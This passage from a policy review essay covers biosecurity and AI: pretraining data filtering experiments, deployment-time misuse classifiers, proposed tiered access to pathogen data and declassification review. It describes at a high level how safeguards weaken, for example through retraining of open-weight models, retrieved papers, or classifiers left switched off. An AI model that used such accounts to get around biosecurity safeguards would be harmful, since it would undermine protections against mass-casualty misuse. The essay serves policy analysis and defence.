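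Many companies retrain open-weight models for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about their products. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject, but it quickly weakened a safeguard that the team had added to another model after training. Most legitimate changes should therefore not teach a filtered model the removed subject.

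Filtering did not stop the models from using retrieved information about the removed subject. The team used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on that subject. Although the filtered models lacked the facts themselves, they did well when they received the relevant abstract with the question.

The team also tried a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It made the models worse at using the abstracts and worked well with filtering. No combination of safeguards withstood every test, however.

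Teaching the models false information was less successful. The team rewrote the removed papers to include errors and added them to the last stage of training. This often increased the models' scores on WMDP-Bio, possibly because the models still learned the subject's vocabulary from the false papers.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They had no labelled examples of harmful and harmless documents, so they asked Claude to write some, then used these to compare several classifiers.

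The most accurate filter used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller model did almost as well. The team then tried having Sonnet check the documents that the smaller model flagged, but this slightly raised the trained model's score on questions about weapons instead of lowering it. The team suspects that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones used to test the filters. If so, a filter's accuracy on synthetic documents is a poor guide to how well it will work.

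Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 points of an 8.7-point advantage over guessing, or about a third. Scores on general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, writing and code did not fall significantly. At stricter settings, chemistry and biology scores fell first.

The most effective of the four filters O'Brien's team tested removed about half of the model's advantage on the multiple-choice test, by the same calculation. The two experiments used different questions, models and corpora, so the difference in results doesn't prove that one filter was better. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject for a filter to remove.

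### Filtering parts of documents and larger models

Both experiments removed whole documents. If a long, otherwise harmless document contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter has to discard the whole document or keep that paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that works on individual tokens, so it can hide the paragraph and leave the rest.

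The researchers chose to remove medicine while trying to preserve the rest of biology. Medicine is much easier to test than weapons knowledge, because even a small model can learn enough of it to show a difference. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The token filter reduced models' biology ability less than a document filter that removed the same amount of medical ability. Both filters had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the strongest token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams.

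The 7,000-fold difference in computing power describes how much of the benefit of a larger training run the filter cancels. It does not mean that the filtered model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. The result is still encouraging for developers, who might have expected filtering to work less well on larger models.

The trend may not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past a filter, or from documents it finds through search. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that models could also infer unsafe knowledge from documents that a filter has correctly judged harmless. An experiment at 1.8 billion parameters can't rule out either possibility for models hundreds of times larger.

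Filtering also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately changed some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing more text, but the models then learned everything else somewhat less well.

Filtering a subject out of the training data can make a model better at learning to refuse questions about it. In the experiment, the model trained with the strongest token filter was then trained to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents did worse and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

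### Filtering viral data from biological models

Developers of biological models can filter more simply, because sequence databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 used this information to leave out viral data. The exclusion weakened ESM3 mostly on viral proteins. Its effect on Evo 2 is harder to measure, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

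In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a more controlled test (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, some on the full dataset and others with some or all viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%.

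The team tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effect of a mutation, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins. It barely changed their performance on other proteins, apart from a slight improvement on the folding task.

The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it had for medical text. Unfiltered models got much better at predicting mutations in viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without proteins labelled as viral gained 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

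The results behind these averages varied widely between viruses. In the largest model tested for this, one virus family accounted for about 78% of the loss on the fill-in task. Most of the effect on that task involved human viruses that were not on the study's list of pathogens of particular concern. The tests measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not whether the models could help someone cause harm.

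The study provides evidence on whether biological data can be restricted precisely, which the National Academies and Bloomfield and colleagues dispute. When the team removed only some virus families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. The narrowest filter also achieved much of the effect of the broadest one. At 650 million parameters, removing about 42 times as many entries increased the effect only 1.6 times. Both results support Bloomfield and colleagues' case for controlling a small part of the data. But the filters removed whole groups of viruses, so the study doesn't test the National Academies' objection about individual data points.

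The protection did not last in models whose weights anyone can change, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Yet some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that only 1.4% of notable specialised biological models have filtering or any other safeguard, compared with 95% of leading language models.

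### What developers say they filter

OpenAI has made one of the clearest public statements about filtering biology. It said it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of an open-weight model it released in August 2025, and had reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the statement.

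Other American companies have been less specific. By August 2025, Google, Meta and Anthropic had also mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no company had given precise details of what it removed, how and how much it removed, or whether the filter worked. Stella Biderman, who had the idea for their study, told Fortune that AI companies keep these details secret because of competition and concerns about copyright.

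In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work. "Basic" can cover very different practices, and a company that says it filters harmful content doesn't necessarily filter biology. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, released in November. The company filtered out sexual content and personal data but left filters for other specific harms to future models. It did test whether the finished model would help with biological weapons.

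Chinese open-weight models matter here because people all over the world can download them. Reflection AI compares its own model with two of them, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8-Max. The developers that these researchers cite as examples of filtering are all Western, but the researchers were not surveying the industry, so this is not evidence that Chinese companies don't filter.

Filtering training data makes a developer's own model less dangerous, but it has less effect on the overall danger if another developer's equally capable, unfiltered model is free to download.

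### The case for safeguards at the time of use

Anthropic has not made filtering its main defence against biological misuse since its 2025 experiment. An employee who works on the company's safeguards has publicly explained why. Removing only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect. Making a model truly unhelpful for misuse would probably have required removing a very broad range of chemistry and biology, which would have made it much less useful to scientists. Models are also getting better at finding information themselves.

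Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that check conversations while people use the model. The model keeps its knowledge of virology, and the classifiers try to block only dangerous requests. If someone finds a way around them, Anthropic can update them without training a new model. A company can also correct false alarms quickly, as with the August 2026 update that made Fable 5 less likely to divert harmless biology questions.

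A mistake in a training filter takes a long time to correct, because a developer may not discover it until the model has finished training, and fixing it properly could mean training again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining data as a powerful way to control what models can do, but warns that experiments with it are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce feedback.

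Anthropic did not publish the experiments behind its explanation, which makes the explanation less convincing. The company also did not say how well its filters worked, how much harmless biology they removed, or whether it replaced that biology with similar safe text, a step that helped preserve general knowledge in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The published experiments are more favourable to filtering, but they were run on models far less capable than Anthropic's.

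Safeguards applied when a model is used can also fail for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological weapons classifiers were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A model that had never learned the material could have revealed less of it during that time.

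Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer's classifiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that removing harmful training examples can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also reduce beneficial abilities. A company that runs its own model has more alternatives, and may reasonably decide that a broad filter would remove too much useful science.

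Such a company could also follow Rathi and Radford's suggestion and give the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. It would not have to train both from scratch, because it could make the second by training the filtered model further on the removed material. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique, which confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training so that the developer can remove that part from the public version. Either approach would let vaccine researchers use a model with knowledge that most users don't need, but the company would have to decide whom to trust.

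### Telling developers what to remove

To build a filter, a developer needs examples of what it should remove. Government specialists may know which old reports contain a working method and which only look alarming, but a list of the dangerous ones would show anyone who obtained it what to read. AI companies hold the corpora but may not have staff who can recognise the few dangerous documents in them.

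Researchers have avoided the problem by using substitutes, such as the WMDP-Bio papers and Anthropic's invented examples. These can show whether filtering works in principle, but not whether a filter would catch the documents that most worry governments.

A filter can create an information hazard, because the documents it removes form a small, organised collection on a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the removed documents as a precaution, even though their target was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier also needs protection, because its scores show which documents it rates most dangerous.

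An agency could share fingerprints instead of titles. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a document's text, and nobody can easily turn it back into the original. The developer would calculate the fingerprint of every document in its corpus and remove the matches. But the developer would have the full text of each match, so it would know which documents the agency was worried about. Simple fingerprints would also miss many scans and transcriptions, since changing one letter changes the code.

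If a developer uses a broad filter to remove everything on a large subject, nobody can tell from the keyword list which few documents prompted the decision. But hiding the dangerous documents this way also requires removing many harmless ones, which hinders legitimate research.

Cooperation on nuclear weapons offers a partial precedent. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the agency could safely share, without receiving weapon designs. They tested the classifier on invented conversations, which avoided sharing users' private chats with the government.

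A biological agency could do something similar for training data. It could describe broad types of worrying content, let a developer build a filter from the descriptions, then test the filter on sensitive documents inside a government facility. If the filter missed 40 out of 500, the agency could tell the developer the miss rate was 8% without identifying any of the documents. The developer would then know the filter needed work, but not what to change. Each hint about how to improve the filter would reveal a little more about the documents.

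Sensitive biology is harder to filter out of training data than nuclear weapons information. In the United States, one department holds most of the expertise on nuclear weapon design, and the law has long treated that information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Knowledge about dangerous pathogens is spread across universities, companies, and health, agriculture and defence agencies, and much of it was never secret. The agencies would have to agree on what to remove before they could advise a developer.

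The nuclear classifier's task is also easier in one respect, because it runs on conversations, where a user's questions may reveal what they are trying to do. A training filter runs only on documents, and the choice to keep or remove one applies to every future user, including vaccine researchers and people who want to cause an outbreak.

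## Should the riskiest biological datasets be open only to vetted users?

Filtering works only if every developer leaves the dangerous data out, and anyone with a copy of that data can use it to retrain an open-weight model. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues want to restrict access to the most dangerous new measurements of pathogens before they reach the web. Researchers could still use these data, but only after someone had checked their identity and, for the riskiest data, their intended use.

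*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, called for restrictions on "a narrow set of pathogen data". A longer paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives the details. The idea grew out of a 2025 meeting that marked fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists had debated the risks of genetic engineering. Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to the *Science* abstract, they endorsed an earlier and more general call that came out of the 2025 meeting. Their endorsement is therefore evidence of support for some control of access to data, but not for these particular rules.

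### The five levels

The scale runs from BDL-0 to BDL-4. Its name is modeled on the biosafety levels, which set how carefully laboratories must contain a microbe, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use it | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | People with a managed account | Access logs, download limits, alerts about unusual activity |
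| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, persist or escape detection | People with a confirmed identity | Hardware security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a specific use | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become worse than known strains | People who have passed advance screening | A trusted research environment with closer monitoring |

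The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, whereas the Federal Select Agent Program works from a list of named organisms. This makes sense for AI, because one dataset about a dangerous virus may be harmless while another is not, but it also makes the levels harder to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules as too vague because they ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, yet their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They want a later rulebook to name the virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data that belong at each level. Until someone writes it, two careful scientists could give the same dataset different levels.

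Some of the safeguards are also much more mature than others. Access logs, download limits and hardware keys are ordinary security tools. Hidden marks in biological data are still easily lost when someone edits it, and the paper warns that they should be hard to plant as false evidence against an innocent user. Another proposed safeguard would hide sensitive data even from the people who run the computers, but the paper says that doing this durably throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible".

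In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Bioinfohazards*, Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. She says that nobody tracks such datasets well enough to give real numbers. A percentage of all data is a poor measure of the burden on science, because a small dataset can be very important. Pannu mentions that one public sequence archive holds more than 40 petabytes, so 1% of it would be more than 400 terabytes. The Protein Data Bank, which made protein-folding models possible, takes up less than one terabyte. The number of laboratories affected is a better guide, and if Pannu's estimate is right, the burden at the top levels would be small.

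### New data, review and appeals

The restrictions would apply only to data that scientists create after the rules take effect. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that removing existing data from the internet would be impossible and probably not worth the effort.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The lead scientist on a project would propose a level for the data before collecting any, ideally using a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would then check the choice by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to a separate, neutral body.

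The proposed appeals process responds to problems at NIH, where committees decide who may use human genetic data. The committees can take months, some researchers have found their decisions arbitrary, and refusals are difficult or impossible to challenge. The proposal calls for an independent board, partly because NIH funds much of the research it oversees. The rules would also apply to private companies, which most American research oversight does not cover. If Congress is slow, the proposal would accept temporary rules from NIH, but those would leave out most private laboratories.

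During a significant outbreak, policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen causing it.

### How a trusted research environment works

Researchers usually download a dataset and analyse it on their own computers. In a trusted research environment, the data stays on a secure system and the researcher sends a program to it. For example, if a botanical garden's tulip trials were sensitive, a botanist could submit a program that calculates the average flowering date of each variety, and a reviewer would check the averages before releasing them. The botanist would never hold the trial records, so could not post them online by mistake.

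OpenSAFELY, a British system set up in 2020, lets researchers study the health records of most people in England without seeing any individual's record, and it publishes a log of every program that runs on the real data. A similar system for pathogen data would need reviewers to check for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as private information.

NIH's All of Us programme is the main American example of vetted access. In June 2026 it released data from more than 747,000 participants, including over 535,000 whole genomes (NIH, 2026). A researcher's institution must first sign a contract that makes it responsible for the researcher's conduct. The researcher then takes a training course, passes an exam, accepts a code of conduct and posts a public description of each study. The National Academies call this a passport model because the programme vets the person once and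 does not review every request. For its older database, dbGaP, NIH reviews each request separately, even when two come from the same scientist.

All of Us shows that many people can work in a secure environment. But BDL-3 would require approval for each use, a slow step that All of Us avoids, so waiting times at that level could be closer to those at dbGaP.

Trusted research environments are also expensive, and the existing ones were not built for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress fund a shared platform and that user fees help cover its running costs. But public funding can be unreliable. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database* that NIH released its record-sized All of Us dataset just as the programme's funding was being cut.

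### What happens to a model trained inside

A trained model can carry much of a dataset's value out of a secure system, even if no record leaves. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that restricting BDL-3 or BDL-4 data would achieve nothing if someone then published a model trained on it. The longer paper therefore proposes barring researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Researchers could export other models after safety tests, with conditions on how people use them.

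All of Us is stricter, because researchers can build a model inside its system but cannot take any model out. The National Academies think this may make the programme a poor example for data intended for AI training. But they also think it usefully shows that an organisation can keep the data, the model and the users' work in one controlled place. Outside scientists could then query the model without having a copy of it. The operator would need to limit the number of queries, since someone with enough answers could train an imitation.

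NIH already has rules for AI models trained on controlled human genomic data. The NIH notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classes generative models trained on this data, including their weights, as "data derivatives", so the same restrictions apply to a model as to its training data. Researchers may train such a model with NIH's approval, but they can share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must not keep it when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They also can't paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

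NIH called these rules interim. Two months later, it asked researchers how to stop models from leaking controlled data while still allowing people to develop and share the models (*Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

This is a good precedent for treating a model as seriously as its training data, but NIH is worried about a different risk, that a model might reveal a volunteer's genome. If tests showed that it could not, sharing the model would be reasonable. A model trained on virus measurements could be dangerous even if it never reproduced any of them, because it could have learned to predict which changes make a virus more harmful. Tests for leaked records would miss this, so a pathogen scheme would need tests of what the model can do.

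NIH's latest proposal would do little to restrict access to pathogen data. The draft policy, published in December 2025, would require controlled access for many kinds of human data (NIH, 2025). Repositories would have to review requests in advance, verify users' identities and meet a federal security standard. Registration alone would not count as controlled access, so BDL-1 might not qualify. The draft excludes research that involves only non-human data. NIH also proposed to remove non-human genomes from its genomic data policy, which would leave them under its general data-sharing rules.

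### Does a dangerous ability need closely matching data?

Restricting these datasets to vetted users relies on the assumption that a model learns a dangerous ability mainly from data closely related to that ability. If a model could learn how human viruses behave from data on bacteria, plants and harmless viruses, restricting a narrow set of measurements would achieve little.

The filtering experiments in the previous section partly support the assumption, because biological models trained without viral data did much worse on viruses. But larger versions of those models still predicted viral mutations somewhat better than smaller ones. Some of that ability evidently came from data on other organisms or from viral proteins that the filter missed.

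These experiments also tested the wrong data for the scheme's most important claim, because they removed sequences and, in some cases, structures, which belong mostly at BDL-1, while the top levels are for functional data. Nobody has yet shown how much a model gains from functional data once it has all the public sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are preliminary and call for experiments that include and exclude particular datasets. In The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu says biologists are divided. Some think sequences alone could produce a very capable model. Others think sequences show only what exists in nature, and that a model needs data from experiments on cause and effect to design something that works.

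If the first group is right, the proposal restricts the wrong data, because the valuable material would be sequences, and enormous quantities of those are already public. If the second group is right, functional data is unusually well suited to being controlled, because few people have the expertise and laboratory needed to produce it. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same public sequences and giving only one of them functional data, perhaps from a virus that infects bacteria. If the two performed about equally well, there would be little reason to build BDL-3 and BDL-4.

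The National Academies reached a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. In 2025 they doubted that anyone can pick out the risky data, and argued that leading models depend on using all the data available, so excluding large parts of it would be impractical and would probably hinder research. They recommended that the government create more public biological data and keep careful records of its origin. However, their argument is about leaving data out of training altogether, and under the proposed levels a vaccine researcher could still train a model on BDL-4 data inside a secure environment. This addresses the concern about hindering research better than the doubt about identifying risky data, because someone still has to decide which datasets to restrict.

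### How much the scheme would do about language models

Pannu and her colleagues designed the levels for biological AI models. Pannu (2025) separated two risks in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Language models could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack by explaining existing knowledge to non-experts. Biological models could make the worst possible attack worse by helping an expert design something new. Pannu recommended data controls mainly for the second risk. For language models, she asked Congress to fund closer government testing of what they can do.

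The controlled data would consist mostly of sequences, structures and measurements, whereas language models learn mostly from prose. A declassified weapons report would fall outside the scheme both because it is old and because it is written text. A new journal article could also fall outside it. A laboratory might keep its measurements at BDL-4 but publish a paragraph explaining what they showed, and language models learn most easily from text in that form. Reviewers at a trusted research environment could stop a visiting researcher from leaving with such a paragraph, but the proposal describes no equivalent check on what the laboratory that produced the data writes about it.

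The scheme would still have some effect on language models. A corpus builder could not turn a restricted database into prose, as *TheBioCollection* did with public ones. Restrictions would also matter for AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out tasks with little supervision. Pannu testified that agents are making specialised biological models easier for non-experts to use. An agent could find a public dataset, download an open-weight biological model and train it further on that data. It could not do this with data it had no permission to access, unless it broke into the system.

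The levels therefore offer very little to someone mainly worried about a chatbot that has absorbed old reports or published methods. They are better suited to large new collections of measurements that a developer might otherwise use to train a biological model or convert into text.

### The managed-access proposal

In May 2026 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American non-profit, published a broader plan by Jon Judd, one of its policy fellows. The levels are meant to keep a small amount of data from people who might misuse it, whereas Judd wants to make federal biological data of all kinds easier to use and treats security as a condition for doing so. A scientist who studies microbial diversity may have to deal with ten or more databases, each with its own forms and waiting times.

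The plan would start with a pilot run by the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Each agency would keep its own data, but researchers could search all of it through one interface and analyse sensitive datasets where they are stored. It builds on the "Web of Biological Data", a proposed single point of entry. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology asked Congress to create this web, but no law had established it when Judd wrote.

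Judd proposes three kinds of access. For most data, including most sequences, users would click to accept standard terms. For moderately sensitive data, the system would confirm that the user belongs to a recognised research institution or company. Riskier data would carry extra conditions that depend on the type of risk. For example, users of human genomes would need privacy training and ethics approval, while users of data on the properties of select agents would need biosafety credentials and would be monitored.

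The two proposals could be combined, with the Biosecurity Data Levels used to decide which pathogen datasets get extra conditions, but they differ on ordinary virus sequences. Under the Biosecurity Data Levels, new sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes would be at BDL-1, which requires a managed account with logging. Judd would restrict only the sequences of select agents and leave most sequence data as open as it is now. Judd's approach is less trouble for researchers, but requiring credentials at a new federal portal would not stop anyone from downloading the many select agent sequences that are already public.

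Judd's pilot would rely on agencies to contribute datasets voluntarily, and individual scientists may also need a reason to cooperate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, discusses a related plan by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) to restrict access to the riskiest biological AI tools. Its author serves on academic promotion committees and says these committees reward open code and open models but would give little credit for a carefully restricted release. Scientists who restrict access to their datasets would probably face the same problem.

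### The COVID-19 test case

A second essay by the same author, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applies the levels to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells, and vaccine companies had begun choosing designs. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Many of those early laboratory studies would probably have produced BDL-3 or BDL-4 data.

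The proposed exemption for outbreaks is meant for this situation, but it would have been hardest to use when it was most needed. An expert panel would have had to decide whether a few dozen cases of an unknown illness justified lifting the restrictions, and the panel might not yet have met. The essay supports the proposal in general but argues for an exemption that does not depend on a committee's deliberations.

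The genome would have been easier to get than the functional laboratory studies. It would have been at BDL-1, so a vaccine designer would have needed an account, as with GISAID, but not a panel's approval. The functional studies would have required that approval, and if it had taken months, as it sometimes does at NIH, it might not have come before the first volunteer received a vaccine.

The exemption may also be too narrow, which changing its speed would not fix. In the longer paper, it covers data about the pathogen causing the outbreak. Read literally, it would leave data about related pathogens restricted, although vaccine designers could need that data first. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that vaccine designers could work so quickly in 2020 because years of research on an earlier, related virus had shown them which protein to target.

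Lifting a restriction also can't be undone, because functional data about a new virus stays public after the outbreak ends, when the virus may still be dangerous. It might be better to approve outbreak laboratories in many countries in advance and give them immediate access to all relevant data, including data on related viruses. New data from patients could stay open for the first few months unless the board objected. Scientists without approval would still lose some time, and in 2020 nobody could have predicted which scientists would make a useful discovery.

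### Data that is already public

Critics can fairly ask why anyone would guard new data when so much is already available. Bloomfield and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, which its developers had left out of the original training data. The model became better at predicting other human viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape immunity. This supports the claim that a model's abilities depend on matching training data, but it also shows that people can restore part of the missing ability with existing sequences.

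This objection applies particularly to BDL-1, which would include viral protein structures that a program has predicted from a sequence. Anyone with a public sequence and a public folding model can reproduce these structures, so restricting access to them would mainly inconvenience honest users.

The case for limiting access to vetted users is stronger for functional data, because much of what future models might learn from has not been measured yet. Pannu expects large investments in new datasets, and these have begun. The OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million for life-science datasets in September 2026. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) say in *Public Data for Health* that these datasets will be "broadly available to researchers". NIH's branch of the Genesis Mission is also preparing data for models of human biology. Most of this work concerns human cells and medicines, and would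 be at BDL-0. But a project of similar size on dangerous viruses could produce more functional data than scientists have published so far, and its funders could set the terms of access before it started.

### Unequal access and one country acting alone

Vetting can easily favour people who already have advantages. A university with a security office can meet a strict federal standard, while a small laboratory may not be able to afford it. AMIA (2026), a professional society for medical informatics, made this point about NIH's draft policy and asked the agency to avoid detailed security rules that burden institutions with few resources. User fees could add to the problem. Judd wants a standard way for new institutions to join, so that the system does not repeat existing inequalities. A well-funded research environment could even reduce those inequalities, because a scientist with an ordinary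 laptop could use its computers.

Inequality between countries is harder to fix. Countries that provide biological samples already have reason to feel cheated. *Your Records Trained the Algorithm. What Did You Get Back?* (Scott, 2026) reports that a United Nations fund set up to collect a share of the profits from genetic sequence data had received only $6,000 two years after its creation, against an expected $1 billion a year. If an American board decided whether scientists in those countries could use data derived from their own outbreaks, their governments might stop sharing samples, which would damage the early warning systems that protect everyone. Giving the country that supplied a sample guaranteed access to the resulting data would reduce this risk.

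NIH's rules also bar institutions in "countries of concern", including China and Russia, from its controlled-access repositories. A scheme for pathogen data that copied these rules would exclude some of the world's major virology laboratories. But Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules, because risky work could otherwise move to where the rules are weakest. It would be hard to ask China to restrict its data while refusing Chinese scientists any access to American data.

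Pannu is fairly optimistic that governments can agree. A pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a government because it would spread to that government's own people, so China has as much reason as the United States to keep such data from terrorists. RAND's *Rebuilding Trust in Global Biosecurity* (2026) is less optimistic, and describes strategic rivalry as already determining who shares sequence data and with whom. Both could be right, since governments often fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit.

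Access restrictions by the United States alone could still have some effect. Most of the data that would fall into the higher levels comes from American laboratories, according to the summary of *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast discussion by Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026). Foreign laboratories could publish their own measurements, but a model trained on those would lack the information in the American data unless the two sets largely overlapped. How long the restrictions remained useful would depend on how quickly other countries could repeat the experiments, which cheaper automated laboratories are likely to speed up.

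## How could a review before release take AI training into account?

The Biosecurity Data Levels would not cover old reports or most of the prose in new papers. The main control on these documents is a review by an official, a research institution or an editor before release. Most rules for these reviews don't explain how the possible use of a document in AI training should affect the decision.

### How reviewers judge harm now

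In the United States, an official who reviews a classified record asks whether its release could damage national security. The 2009 executive order on classification expects officials to be able to identify or describe that damage. After 25 years, the agency needs an exemption to keep the record secret. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2006 that the Justice Department alone had reviewed some 30 million pages for declassification in the preceding years.

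Declassifying a record doesn't require an agency to publish it. FAS's *Trump Demotes DNI to Empower AG Barr* points out that intelligence officials often withhold information that is no longer secret because another law protects it.

Officials who answer Freedom of Information Act requests have less choice. They must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts of a record, and danger alone does not make information exempt. In 2011, in a case about Navy explosives, the Supreme Court ruled that agencies had read one exemption too broadly when they used it to withhold unclassified information that might help someone cause harm. An agency therefore needs another legal ground to withhold a dangerous but unclassified biology report.

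Researchers, institutions and journal editors make most of the decisions about scientific papers, with little help from federal policy. Official reviews also miss a lot of relevant research. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, note that the government's advisory board admitted earlier policies had captured only a small fraction of it.

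### Assumptions that AI training weakens

Reviewers have often been able to count on obscurity, because a report in a box reaches only people who know it exists, and years may pass before one of them asks for it. Obscurity was never complete protection. Atanda and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started a biological weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, although its plans for large-scale use came to nothing.

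Crawlers further weaken the protection that obscurity gives a report, but models usually retain little of a report that is rarely copied. Web search probably matters more for most old records, because it lets a chatbot find a posted report for someone who didn't know what to look for. A report can also become less obscure as historians, bloggers and encyclopedias repeat its findings. A reviewer should therefore consider how often others are likely to restate a finding, as well as how many people will read the original.

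Reviewers also tend to read records one at a time. American rules let an agency classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something damaging, but a reviewer can apply this rule only if they know what else is public. In a 2024 presentation to the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on declassification, the Defense Department separated exemptions that software could predict from those that depend on context. It said some would always need human review, and reviewers would need software to show them the wider context.

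Agencies are already trying AI for this work, mainly to save time. Federal News Network's *DoD study sees 'big breakthrough' with using AI for declassification* describes a Defense Department project, led by a University of Maryland laboratory, that used machine learning to manage and declassify records. According to NDTV's *Trump Administration Used AI To Declassify JFK Files, Raising Privacy Concerns*, intelligence officials used AI to speed up their review of files on the assassination of President Kennedy. Faster review alone would put more text online without addressing the compilation effect. A more useful program would search for public documents that fill in the gaps in a record awaiting review. The agency would have to run it on a secure system, because the program would be assembling the compilation that the agency was worried about.

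Reviewers also can no longer assume that officials can reverse a mistake. In 1999, Congress required agencies to check declassified records for nuclear weapons information, and the agencies removed some records that researchers could already consult, according to *Withdrawal of previously declassified U.S. federal records*. Removing paper records from an archive prevents most further reading, but deleting a web page leaves any copies in crawls, corpora and models untouched. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on biology and AI, calls access to biological data "often irreversible" after release and concludes that controls must be in place beforehand.

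The permanence of a public release matters more when models are improving. Even if no model in 2026 can interpret a badly scanned, incomplete method, anyone who keeps the scan can give it to a better model in 2030. A reviewer is safer asking what a good specialist could do with the document than what current models can do with it, since a later model may offer similar help to people who aren't specialists.

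### The options open to a reviewer

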